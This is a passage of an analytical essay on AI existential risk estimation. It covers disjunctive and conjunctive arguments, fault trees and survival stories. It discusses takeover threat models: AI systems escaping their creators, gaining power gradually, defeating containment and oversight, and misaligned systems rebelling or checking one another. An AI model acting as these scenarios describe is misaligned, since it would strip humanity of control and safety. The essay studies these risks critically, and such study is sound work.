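Whether a forecaster's total should stay the same after a scenario is ruled out depends on what the forecaster already believed about the alternatives. Two forecasters might each think sudden and gradual progress equally likely and put the total risk at 10%. One puts the risk at 10% in both cases, because she thinks the main danger is powerful AI with the wrong goals, however fast it arrives. The other puts it at 16% if progress is sudden and 4% if it is gradual. Both then become convinced that progress will be gradual. Her total stays at 10%, even though gradual scenarios have replaced all the sudden ones. His should fall to 4%. If he finds new gradual scenarios and stays at 10%, he needs to explain why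 his earlier 4% was too low.

Wei Dai, who had been writing about AI risk for years, seems to have resembled the first person. He told Garfinkel that he and others had noticed problems with the classic arguments long before, and that his own pessimism had mostly rested on other reasons. Garfinkel thinks the old and new arguments share the idea that AI systems would be dangerous if they were more powerful than people and had different goals, and that such differences might be hard to rule out. Someone who based their estimate of the total risk on that idea could reasonably keep the estimate when one detailed version of the argument failed. But they would have to accept the idea on its own merits, and Garfinkel was unsure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument.

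The principle of expected credence can expose one kind of fixed conclusion. Suppose a forecaster who puts the total risk at 10% is about to examine an old scenario closely, and thinks it equally likely to look stronger or weaker afterwards. If it looks stronger, she will go up to 14%. If it looks weaker, she will find another scenario to replace it and stay at 10%. Her expected credence is then 12%, which is inconsistent with her present 10%. To be consistent, she must be willing to fall to 6% if the scenario looks weaker. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI make the same mistake in 2018, by saying that he would accept observations as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort.

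A forecaster whose total never moves passes this test, because its average doesn't move either. But never moving it implies that nothing she could learn about any scenario should change her estimate of the overall risk, which is hard to believe if she reached that estimate by studying scenarios. The same is true of a sceptic who stays at 1% while her reasons for confidence change one after another.

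The change among people who worry about AI is harder to judge, because a group's arguments can change without anyone reasoning badly. Garfinkel recalled in 2020 that average opinion had become less gloomy over the previous three years and that people had come to think a sudden jump less likely. If so, the group's estimate of the total risk had not stayed fixed. But he could not fully explain the change by new evidence, since people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier. He concluded that the community must have made a mistake at some point. Another participant remembered few people changing their minds and attributed the shift mainly to newcomers. A reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* similarly suggested that people who had always worried about misuse had joined the group. But 69% of respondents in the survey had lowered their probability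 for the "Superintelligence" scenario, which suggests that newcomers were not the whole explanation. Distinguishing a sound catch-all from a fixed conclusion would require each person's estimates of the total risk over time and a record of what they had said would change them.

Outside criticism could also reveal a fixed conclusion, but there was little of it. According to *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, nobody qualified was seriously trying to refute the arguments for existential risk from AI, because prominent sceptics thought them too obviously wrong to be worth the time. One reader replied that a lack of good objections is strong evidence for a claim only if many people have had reason to look for them, as they have with "2 + 2 = 4".

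The same is true of missing scenarios. In the worked example, a year with no credible new route lowered the total from 8.8% to 6.8%, because the forecaster thought that people would very probably find one if much was missing. If hardly anyone had been looking, and the chance of a discovery was 10% if much was missing and 5% if her list was nearly complete, a quiet year would have lowered her total only to 8.7%. A forecaster with a sound catch-all can keep nearly the same total through many quiet years if few people are searching, but not if many capable people search in different places and find nothing.

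## The argument from many paths to catastrophe

Some writers argue that if any one of several routes would be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, catastrophe can be likely even though no single route is. This is the many-paths argument, also called the disjunctive argument because it joins the routes with "or". If the argument is sound, each additional route a forecaster learns about is a reason to raise her estimate of the total risk.

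New lists of routes to AI catastrophe keep appearing. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that within about a decade the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. It then looks for scenarios that could have led there. Assuming the bad outcome is a good way to find routes to it, but doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Inferring a high total risk from such a list requires further premises.

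### Routes to failure and requirements for survival

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over people. He set out the wider argument two years later in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He wrote that most discussion had followed one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes its creators and takes over the world. People who focused on that story could miss others, and critics could fairly object that it depended on many specific details. He proposed looking for paths of the form "A or B or C", any one of which could have bad consequences.

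Sotala found these paths by breaking the standard story into parts and listing alternatives for each. An AI system might not need to be superintelligent if it was good enough at biological warfare, cyberattacks or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because a company could release it for profit, or could follow its advice so regularly that the system was in control anyway. He then combined the alternatives into new scenarios. In one, companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems until they depend on them, an idea later writers developed as gradual disempowerment. In another, many fairly weak systems rebel despite poor odds, because waiting would give a stronger rival time to act.

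Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several different routes would each be enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Each route has more than a negligible chance of doing so.
3. The routes can succeed or fail separately, so closing one leaves others open.
4. The chance of at least one is therefore well above the chance of the likeliest.

Sotala's work mainly supports the first step. He gave no probabilities, and he pointed out that his routes overlap, since an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to become far more powerful. The third step is the hardest to establish. His table of alternatives yields 48 combinations of two levels of advantage, four broad sources of capability, three ways of gaining autonomy, and either one AI system or several. These combinations reuse the same few parts, and nearly all require AI systems that act against human interests, so they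 can't be counted as 48 separate chances of disaster.

Some of Sotala's scenarios also fall short of the two forecasters' definition of catastrophe. He included disasters that kill at least ten million people, partly because they could weaken institutions and make a later, worse failure more likely. The forecasters should count these smaller disasters only to the extent that they lead to one that meets their definition.

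In July 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, approached the argument from the other side. Some readers thought he regarded catastrophe as a narrow target that humanity might somehow hit. He replied that survival was the narrow target, and listed sixteen things that need to go right:

- Four concern the state of the world. A leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, for example, and enough time to carry it out.
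- Five concern technical research. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- Seven concern the organisations that build AGI. They must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not leak the technology.

If survival requires A, B and C, then failing any one of them is a route to catastrophe, so Soares's list of requirements is also a list of such routes. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, but gave no probability for any single item. He called the list a toy model and noted that some items can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

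His figure covers only the risk from AI systems with the wrong goals. He left out misuse because he was fairly optimistic about how people would behave if they had overcome all the other obstacles. The total was already above 90%, so including misuse could not have raised it much.

### The chance of at least one

A forecaster who knows the probability of each scenario, but not how the scenarios are related, can still put limits on the chance that at least one happens. That chance lies between the probability of the most likely scenario and the sum of all the probabilities. For ten scenarios at 5% each, the limits are 5% and 50%.

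Here "5%" means the chance that a scenario would lead to catastrophe if no other scenario did so first. Several scenarios could each be on course to cause extinction at the same time, even though humanity can go extinct only once. The relationship between the scenarios determines where the total falls between the limits.

If the ten paths exclude one another, the forecaster can add their 5% chances and get 50%. If they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the chances of the others, each has a 95% chance of not happening. The chance that none happens is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about 40% for at least one. If they always occur together, the total is 5%.

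If the scenarios share a common cause, the total risk falls in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is dangerous in some general way, perhaps because AI systems reliably develop goals that conflict with human ones. In a dangerous world, each of the ten scenarios independently has a 50% chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each scenario still has a 5% chance overall. The chance that at least one happens is just under 10%, because in a dangerous world all ten fail to happen in only one of 1,024 cases.

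| How the scenarios are related | Total with ten | Total with eleven | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 5% | 5% | none |
| They share the common cause | 9.990% | 9.995% | 0.005 points |
| They are independent | 40.1% | 43.1% | 3 points |
| They exclude one another | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The eleventh scenario has a 5% probability in every row. In the common-cause row it adds almost nothing to the total risk, because a dangerous world could already reach catastrophe in ten other ways. A forecaster who thinks the common-cause and independent rows are equally likely to be right should put the total for ten scenarios at about 25%, and the eleventh would add 1.5 percentage points.

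Someone can easily reach 50% by mistake if they judge each of ten scenarios 5% likely on its own and add the results. This counts the same dangerous world many times. The forecasters in earlier sections could add their entries because they filed each catastrophe under its main cause, so no two entries overlapped. With the common cause, ten entries of that kind would share the 10% and come to about 1% each. An eleventh would lower each entry to about 0.9% and leave the total unchanged, dividing the same risk more finely.

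The common cause also matters for prevention. Making one of the ten scenarios impossible would lower the total by only about 0.01 points, while halving the chance that the world is dangerous would halve the total.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its dual

Forecasters can also reach very different totals by describing the same risk differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Soares with Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI treated catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all be true. If a forecaster gives each of six such conditions a 60% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If she instead lists six requirements for survival and gives each 60% in the same way, survival gets 4.7% and catastrophe 95.3%. Someone who chose 60% only because it sounded moderate could arrive at either total.

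A well-known criticism applies to the low figure. *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 post by Yudkowsky, discusses the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which works out to 1.6% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

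Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, identified three errors that people make with this method. They forget that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. People also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and so treat optional stages as necessary. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

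His harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he agreed that people could misuse the method but wanted to see more cases of it failing before calling it a fallacy. Another participant doubted that anybody could adjust some thirty probabilities correctly. If every early stage of cryonics went well, for instance, it would probably be because cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would improve nearly all the later odds.

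Multiplying probabilities is correct if they are right, but people disagree about when they are. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who reached a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Five stages at 90% each give a total of only 59%, and at 80% each the total is about a third. Those totals could be accurate, but to defend them the blogger would have to explain why a world that had already failed at four stages would have a substantial chance of doing well at the fifth.

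The many-paths argument is open to the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many ways an event could happen, then adding the estimates, gives a total that is far too high. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 0.5%. Someone who cannot tell 0.5% from 2% and writes 2% for each gets a total of 40%, when the right answer is 10%. According to the post, people rarely do this sum openly and are more likely to call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

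Reluctance to give high probabilities causes the same error when estimating requirements for survival. Someone who gave each of Soares's sixteen items at most 90%, and treated them as independent, could not put survival above 18.5%. To reach a 90% chance of survival, she would have to give every item about 99.3%, which sounds overconfident even if it is right.

Soares anticipated this objection. He accepted that his requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A society that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He therefore conceded that listing more problems could never lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

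A calculation shows how the concession works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes highly competent about AI, in which case it meets each of the sixteen requirements with 99% probability. Otherwise it meets each with 50%. Survival then has a probability of 8.5%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Multiplying the overall probability of each item, about 55%, as if the items were independent would have given less than 0.01%. A seventeenth requirement lowers the 8.5% by less than a tenth of a point. (Strictly, the floor is slightly below 10%, because even a competent humanity might fail.)

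The total risk in this calculation is above 90% because competence is judged only 10% likely. The length of the list hardly matters once it has more than a few items. Soares supported his pessimism about competence by citing the United States government's response to COVID-19, which he said included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He also thought that most research on aligning AI with human goals did not engage with the lethal problems. A critic answered that the Department of Defense, which he thought much more competent, would probably deal with threats from AGI. They disagree about a single shared cause, and finding another path to catastrophe would not settle that disagreement.

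Sometimes the shared cause favours success. In a later debate over the same arguments, one participant imagined someone claiming that no program could produce art people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds and colour combinations right. Programs now do all of these because the problems were never independent. A reader replied that image generators improved over many attempts in which a bad picture did no harm. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI system is fatal, developers will not have the same chance to learn from mistakes, and solutions from earlier systems would have to work on it the first time.

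### What a list of failures can justify

One reader of Soares's argument objected that people rarely become very confident by listing ways something could fail. He was sure that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine in the next century because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those he could not imagine, not because he could list many ways such a machine might break down. He also trusted, based on the record of millions of earlier flights, that his next flight would not crash. He saw no comparable law or record to support near-certainty about AI catastrophe.

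Without one, he argued, something outside the model might prevent it from applying. Progress in AI could stall for decades, regulation could cripple research, or alignment could turn out to be easy. Another reader gave the first less than a 5% chance and the other two less than 10% each. Even if the three never overlapped, that would leave at least a 75% chance that Soares's model applies. The two readers then found they agreed that a total above 95% needed a stronger argument than a list, and the first reader accepted that a total above 50% might not.

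Soares's list also leaves out a premise. A commenter on his post pointed out that a missed requirement leads to catastrophe only if the resulting AI system can defeat humanity, which Soares treated as nearly certain without saying so. Another participant replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Professional Go players last beat the best program only a year after a program first beat a professional, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human study after about three days of playing against itself. This is good evidence about Go, but defeating humanity may also require laboratories, electricity or soldiers, which a board game does not.

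The omitted premise limits the total risk. If there is a 95% chance that at least one requirement fails, and a 50% chance that an AI system would then defeat humanity, the total is 47.5%, and adding requirements could not raise it above 50%. Takeover plans can also fail for shared reasons. Another commenter observed that people may defeat many plans at once if they notice an AI system's preparations or cut off its power, so considering more plans does not necessarily improve the system's chances much.

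Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, doubted in 2023 that the risk is as disjunctive as its proponents believe. He noted that simple step-by-step models such as Carlsmith's tend to give lower estimates. This could be because the method is biased or because catastrophe really requires several things to happen. He thought the principled answer was to give each explanation some probability, and he leaned towards the second. He felt pressure in his circle to accept the first explanation as settled because Soares had argued for it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low.

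The bias could come from a model's assumptions as well as from how it multiplies probabilities. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's steps frame the task as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The first framing assumes that people are safe unless a chain of events goes wrong, while the second assumes that they are not safe until a chain of events goes right. The choice between them depends partly on what would actually happen if nobody did anything unusual.

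Sempere also worried about which arguments forecasters encounter. A small, capable community had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, and he knew of no community that had put comparable effort into arguments against it. He compared this with Christian theology, where believers have written most of the detailed work. With effort this uneven, people would list routes to catastrophe faster than reasons those routes might fail, even if both were equally easy to find. His own estimate was about 10%, and he thought totals of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably incorrect.

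One person replied that Sempere's circle had gone further than Soares's arguments did. Soares had given reasons to think this particular risk is disjunctive, and people should examine any risk before deciding whether it is disjunctive or conjunctive. The same person thought selection was a minor problem by then, because uneven effort matters much less when looking for a thousandth argument than for a tenth. That is reasonable for broad arguments about AI, which people had debated for many years. It is less convincing for the probability of each step in a newly described scenario, which few people may have tried to refute.

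### Predicting the outcome without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares made a different kind of argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claimed that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. They argue that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." According to *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary that would say only that everyone would "probably" die, they consider this outcome an "easy call" even though they cannot predict when or how it would happen.

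They argue that training produces AI systems with goals nobody chose, that almost none of those goals are best served by keeping humans alive, and that a superintelligence could achieve its goals. People often compare this with chess, where a spectator can be confident that a leading program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. If the comparison holds, the argument provides something like the general law that the perpetual motion critic asked for, since it covers routes to catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

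On this view, a new route to takeover should barely change the total. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence under present conditions, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if so. Her total risk from superintelligence is then 47.5%. A new scenario could raise that by at most 2.5 points, and should usually raise it by less, because she had already assumed that the superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone. Likewise, if biologists proved that one kind of engineered virus could not work, her total should hardly fall. A forecaster who raises her total for every new route but ignores refutations, on the grounds that the outcome does not depend on the route, is being inconsistent.

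The route-independent argument has its own premises, and the estimate of total risk should change when the evidence for those premises does. One critic argued that the chess comparison weakens once people fill in the details. A chess program certainly tries to win, and the rules define winning. According to the critic, an advanced AI might not pursue goals of that kind, and it could "win" by gaining more resources than people have without killing them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise argued that the book's conclusion depends on questions nobody has resolved.

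A list of routes can still support one of the premises. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that an AI system skilled in science and engineering could quickly outperform people because it has many possible advantages, each of which might be enough. For example, engineers can deliberately improve a system for such work, and software can run on more computing power. This is a many-paths argument that AI will become much more capable than people, but it does not establish that such a system would have harmful goals. If a forecaster is already 95% confident that AI will become that capable and only 30% confident that it would have harmful goals, another advantage on the list will barely change her estimate of the total risk.

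The argument also does not cover catastrophes without a superintelligence. Suppose the forecaster with a 47.5% total learns about the accidental war and gives it a 2% chance in the half of cases where nobody builds a superintelligence. If her earlier total left out such catastrophes, it rises by one percentage point.

### Showing the overlap in a fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to track how failures combine in nuclear power stations and other complex systems. The disaster goes at the top, and beneath it are the events that could produce it, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* for one type of catastrophe, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and seizes control.

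An AND gate near the top has six conditions, and this type of catastrophe happens only if all six are met. Superintelligence of this kind must be possible, somebody must build the first self-improving system, and attempts to contain it must fail. Human attempts to give it safe goals must also fail, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

Most of the OR gates are further down. An approach to making the goals safe can fail because nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, engineers make a mistake in carrying it out, or an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each of these can happen before or during the period of rapid self-improvement, so there are ten ways for the approach to fail, and any one of them is enough.

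If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the approach would have a 40% chance of failing, as in the earlier table. Suppose developers rely on this approach alone, and the other five conditions together have a 20% chance of holding if it fails. The total chance of this type of catastrophe is then 8%. An eleventh way for the approach to fail would raise its chance of failure from 40.1% to 43.1%, but the total would rise only from 8.0% to 8.6%, because the AND gate also requires the other five conditions to hold.

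The ten failures are also unlikely to be independent. Barrett and Baum's diagrams include actions people could take to reduce the risk, with arrows to the events each would influence. Encouraging safety research has arrows to every kind of failure before and during self-improvement. These failures recur under three broad approaches, which makes 30 links in all. The links can differ in strength, but the quality of that research would still affect many of the failures together. Someone who drew 30 separate routes would miss this shared influence. In a tree, they can enter the quality of research once and connect it to each failure it affects.

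Some gates are uncertain. Barrett and Baum did not know whether safety would require measures both before and during self-improvement or whether either set would be enough, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each set of measures has an independent 30% chance of failing. If either set is enough, the chance that safety fails is 9%, because both sets must fail. If both are necessary, it is 51%. Someone who considers the two structures equally likely should estimate a 30% chance of failure. Learning which structure is right would change that estimate by 21 points, far more than learning of a new way for one set to fail usually would.

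Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. They also put catch-all items such as "other failure" at several levels of the tree. A new scenario might therefore belong under a catch-all deep in the tree, where several other conditions must also hold. The accidental war would need a new branch at the top, joined by OR to the existing tree, because it requires no superintelligence.

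### When another path adds to the total

Adding a new path to a list raises the combined probability of the listed paths by the chance that the new one leads to catastrophe and none of the others would have. To estimate this chance, a forecaster can take her probability that none of the other paths leads to catastrophe and multiply it by the probability that the new path would do so in that case.

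If the eleven scenarios are independent, the eleventh still has a 5% chance even if none of the first ten occurs. Multiplying that by the 60% chance that none of the ten occurs gives the three percentage points in the table. With the common cause, the absence of all ten would be almost conclusive evidence that the world was not dangerous, and the eleventh scenario's chance would fall from 5% to about 0.005%.

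Scenarios that can happen without the common cause add much more to the total. Suppose the eleventh scenario has the same 5% chance overall but can happen only if the world is not dangerous in the way the other ten require. The total then rises from 10% to 15%. The accidental war is partly like this, because it requires no AI system with hostile goals. It could still happen even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. But it probably shares another cause with takeover, since competition might lead both armies and companies to deploy systems before they are safe.

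For the second forecaster, who had no catch-all, the overlap determines how much a 2% chance of accidental war adds to his 7%. If the war could happen only where a takeover or misuse would have caused a catastrophe anyway, his total stays at 7%. If it never coincides with them, his total is 9%. If it is independent of them, his total is 8.86%. The ratio rule also gave him 8.86%, so using it has the same effect on his total as assuming independence. If he thinks careless deployment makes takeover, misuse and accidental war all more likely, 8.86% is too high.

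The first forecaster should make the same calculation for the routes she has named. But if her catch-all was a real estimate, it already includes any risk the war adds to those routes.

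## Newly noticed ways of surviving

People can also think of new ways humanity might survive. If a forecaster built her total by listing routes to catastrophe, a new way of surviving may not change that total, because "no catastrophe" already included it. Suppose the first forecaster reads that rival AI systems could hold one another in check. She can divide her 90% between that future and all the other safe ones, and her total stays at 10% unless the idea also makes some route to catastrophe look less likely.

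Someone else might list the ways humanity could survive and treat the rest as catastrophe. Noticing a new way of surviving would then lower their estimate of the total risk.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk this way. A survival story is a described way in which humanity avoids destruction by AI, and they discuss four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
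- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

They see serious difficulties with each way of surviving. Money and talent are flowing into AI, so the scientific barriers would have to be very strong. A lasting ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country and company gains by continuing to develop AI. Companies want AI workers that will help them beat competitors, which sets those systems against some people from the start. And oversight would have to work almost perfectly for the thousands of years the authors consider, even though human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail.

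Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To find the chance of that, they multiply four probabilities:

Catastrophe requires all four ways of surviving to fail, so its probability is the product of four terms, each conditional on the earlier failures: P(catastrophe) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail).

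They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Heads means humanity survives, and tails means tossing the next coin. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so multiplying the probabilities is correct even if the stories are related.

The table gives their worked examples. The middle columns hold each story's chance of success if the stories before it have failed.

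| Example | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These are illustrations. The paper concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist's numbers are inappropriate given the difficulties. It argues that someone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, she must then give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of saving humanity.

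Two of their figures are wrong. They write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance of catastrophe is 6,561 times the optimist's, and their chances of survival differ by a factor of less than three. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and report a total chance of catastrophe between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32% for four stories at 25% each, since 24% would be right for five.

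### Adding a fifth story

Suppose the pessimist learns of a fifth story and gives it a 10% chance of success if the other four fail. Her total falls from 65.6% to 59.0%. If the moderate optimist gives a fifth story 50%, his total falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. In general, if *s* is the chance that the new story succeeds when all the others have failed,

new total = (1 − *s*) × old total.

With ten survival stories at 10% each, the pessimist's total risk of catastrophe would be 35%, and with twenty it would be 12%. A long enough list of survival stories can make catastrophe look very unlikely, just as Soares's list of things that must go right can make survival look unlikely.

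The ratio rule gives a slightly different answer. The pessimist's credence in the fifth story is 10% of 65.6%, or about 6.6%. The ratio rule would take part of that from the four older survival stories, leaving her total risk at 61.3%. The survival-story method takes it all from catastrophe, which makes sense here because the fifth story matters only in futures where the other four have failed. Learning of it therefore gives her no reason to think any of them less likely.

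The calculation depends heavily on the condition "if the other four fail". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. Survival stories can share weaknesses too. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the need for near-perfect reliability is a problem for both alignment and oversight, and that conflict between AI systems and people would make both harder.

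### Rival AI systems

Dung's example of a survival story the method misses is a future in which powerful AI systems keep one another in check. The systems may grow more powerful without limit, so there is no plateau. Many or even all of them may have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed. People may be unable to control some of them at all, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares this with the present, in which no single person has the power to destroy humanity and large groups who wanted to would struggle to coordinate.

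Aschenbrenner (2021) had already raised the idea in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, when reviewing Carlsmith's report. He pointed out that competition restrains powerful countries and companies whose aims are bad for other people, and expected it to restrain AI systems too. He also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another, and found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way.

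Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans, even though humans restrain one another and no single human has taken over the world. He imagined evenly matched AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They could hold one another back indefinitely while people lost all influence. He also saw an obvious reason for the systems to fail together, since if nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He expected rivalry between misaligned systems to be a temporary fix at best, though he took some comfort from the chance that people could bargain with several weaker systems instead of facing a united bloc.

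Carlsmith's reply is a reason to lower *s*, the chance that rivalry protects people once alignment and oversight have failed. Even if the moderate optimist thinks rivalry would protect people in half of all futures with extremely powerful AI, some of the systems may be on humanity's side in most of those futures. If he sets *s* at 10% instead of 50%, his total falls only to 5.6%, not to 3.1%.

In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted rival AI systems as a fifth story. They offered a simple model of why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that an extremely powerful system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system dominates the world, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. If there are many systems, about a tenth are aligned. If all the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about a tenth of the world's resources,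 which is enough for humanity to survive.

They gave several reasons to doubt this result. The systems might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and making a system aligned might also make it weaker. Carlsmith's point about shared failure is another reason, because if the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, depending on whether anyone has solved the problem, the chance of survival is back to 10% however many systems there are.

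The model also differs from Dung's story, in which all the systems might be misaligned. The reply relates the fifth story to "scalable oversight", research on using weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. Scalable oversight needs some trustworthy systems, so it does not cover a balance of power among systems that are all hostile or indifferent to people.

### Whether the four stories already included it

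A forecaster who adds rival AI systems to her list of ways to survive should first check whether she has already counted them under one of the four headings. In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues described misaligned systems locked in stable conflict as a limiting case of oversight, and rescue by God or aliens as a special case of it. They placed futures in which humans merge with AI under alignment. Dung objects that rivalry is at best an unusual kind of oversight, because people need not detect or disable anything.

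Whether the pessimist already counted a possibility in her estimate matters more than what she called it. Suppose her 10% for oversight included 6% for control by people and 4% for rivalry among AI systems. Listing the two separately leaves her total at 65.6%. If the whole 10% was for control by people, adding rivalry as a fifth story at 10% correctly lowers her total to 59.0%. If she had counted rivalry at 4% but now thinks it deserves 10% in cases where the other stories fail, she should first cut oversight to 6%, which makes her total 61.7%. If she left oversight at 10%, she would count the 4% for rivalry twice.

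The question has no answer for the numbers in the paper's table, because they are round figures chosen to show how the method works, and nobody arrived at them by considering particular futures.

### Other ways of surviving

A forecaster could try to account for missed stories by adding an item for all other ways of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues mention this option in the original paper and see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist. Dung's objection to a "none of the above" category applies here, since the forecaster would choose its probability without considering what it contains. Past industrial disasters could give her some basis for estimating the probability of unlisted routes to catastrophe, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built extremely powerful AI and survived in unexpected ways.

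How much an unlisted survival story matters depends on the probabilities given to the four listed ones. To bring her total risk below 5%, the pessimist would have to give the unlisted story more than a 92% chance of success if the listed ones fail. The moderate optimist would need only a little over 20%. The claim that the risk is at least 5% is therefore secure against missed stories for someone as gloomy as the pessimist, but not for the moderate optimist.

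In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it with predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison favours their view because people know from experience why guests miss parties, whereas nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

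Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a play-money market created by Yudkowsky, gives a rough idea of how much weight people give to unlisted good outcomes. Traders bet on what the reason will be if the outcome is good. At one point they gave 16% to the catch-all option, something wonderful that no listed option describes well, and 1.5% to a balance among competing AGIs. In another snapshot the catch-all was at 8%, and a different option was at 33% in one snapshot and 1.3% in the other. Prices this unstable are weak evidence. The market also requires an okay outcome to have at least a fifth of the best value the future could have had, which is a much higher standard than survival. According to the market's description, the meaning of the catch-all may change as people add options, which is also true of a forecaster's catch-all.

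### Bounds from both sides

Dung proposes using both kinds of list to estimate a range for the risk. A list of routes to catastrophe can miss some, so he treats the risk calculated from it as a lower bound. The list of survival stories may also be incomplete, which makes the risk calculated from it an upper bound.

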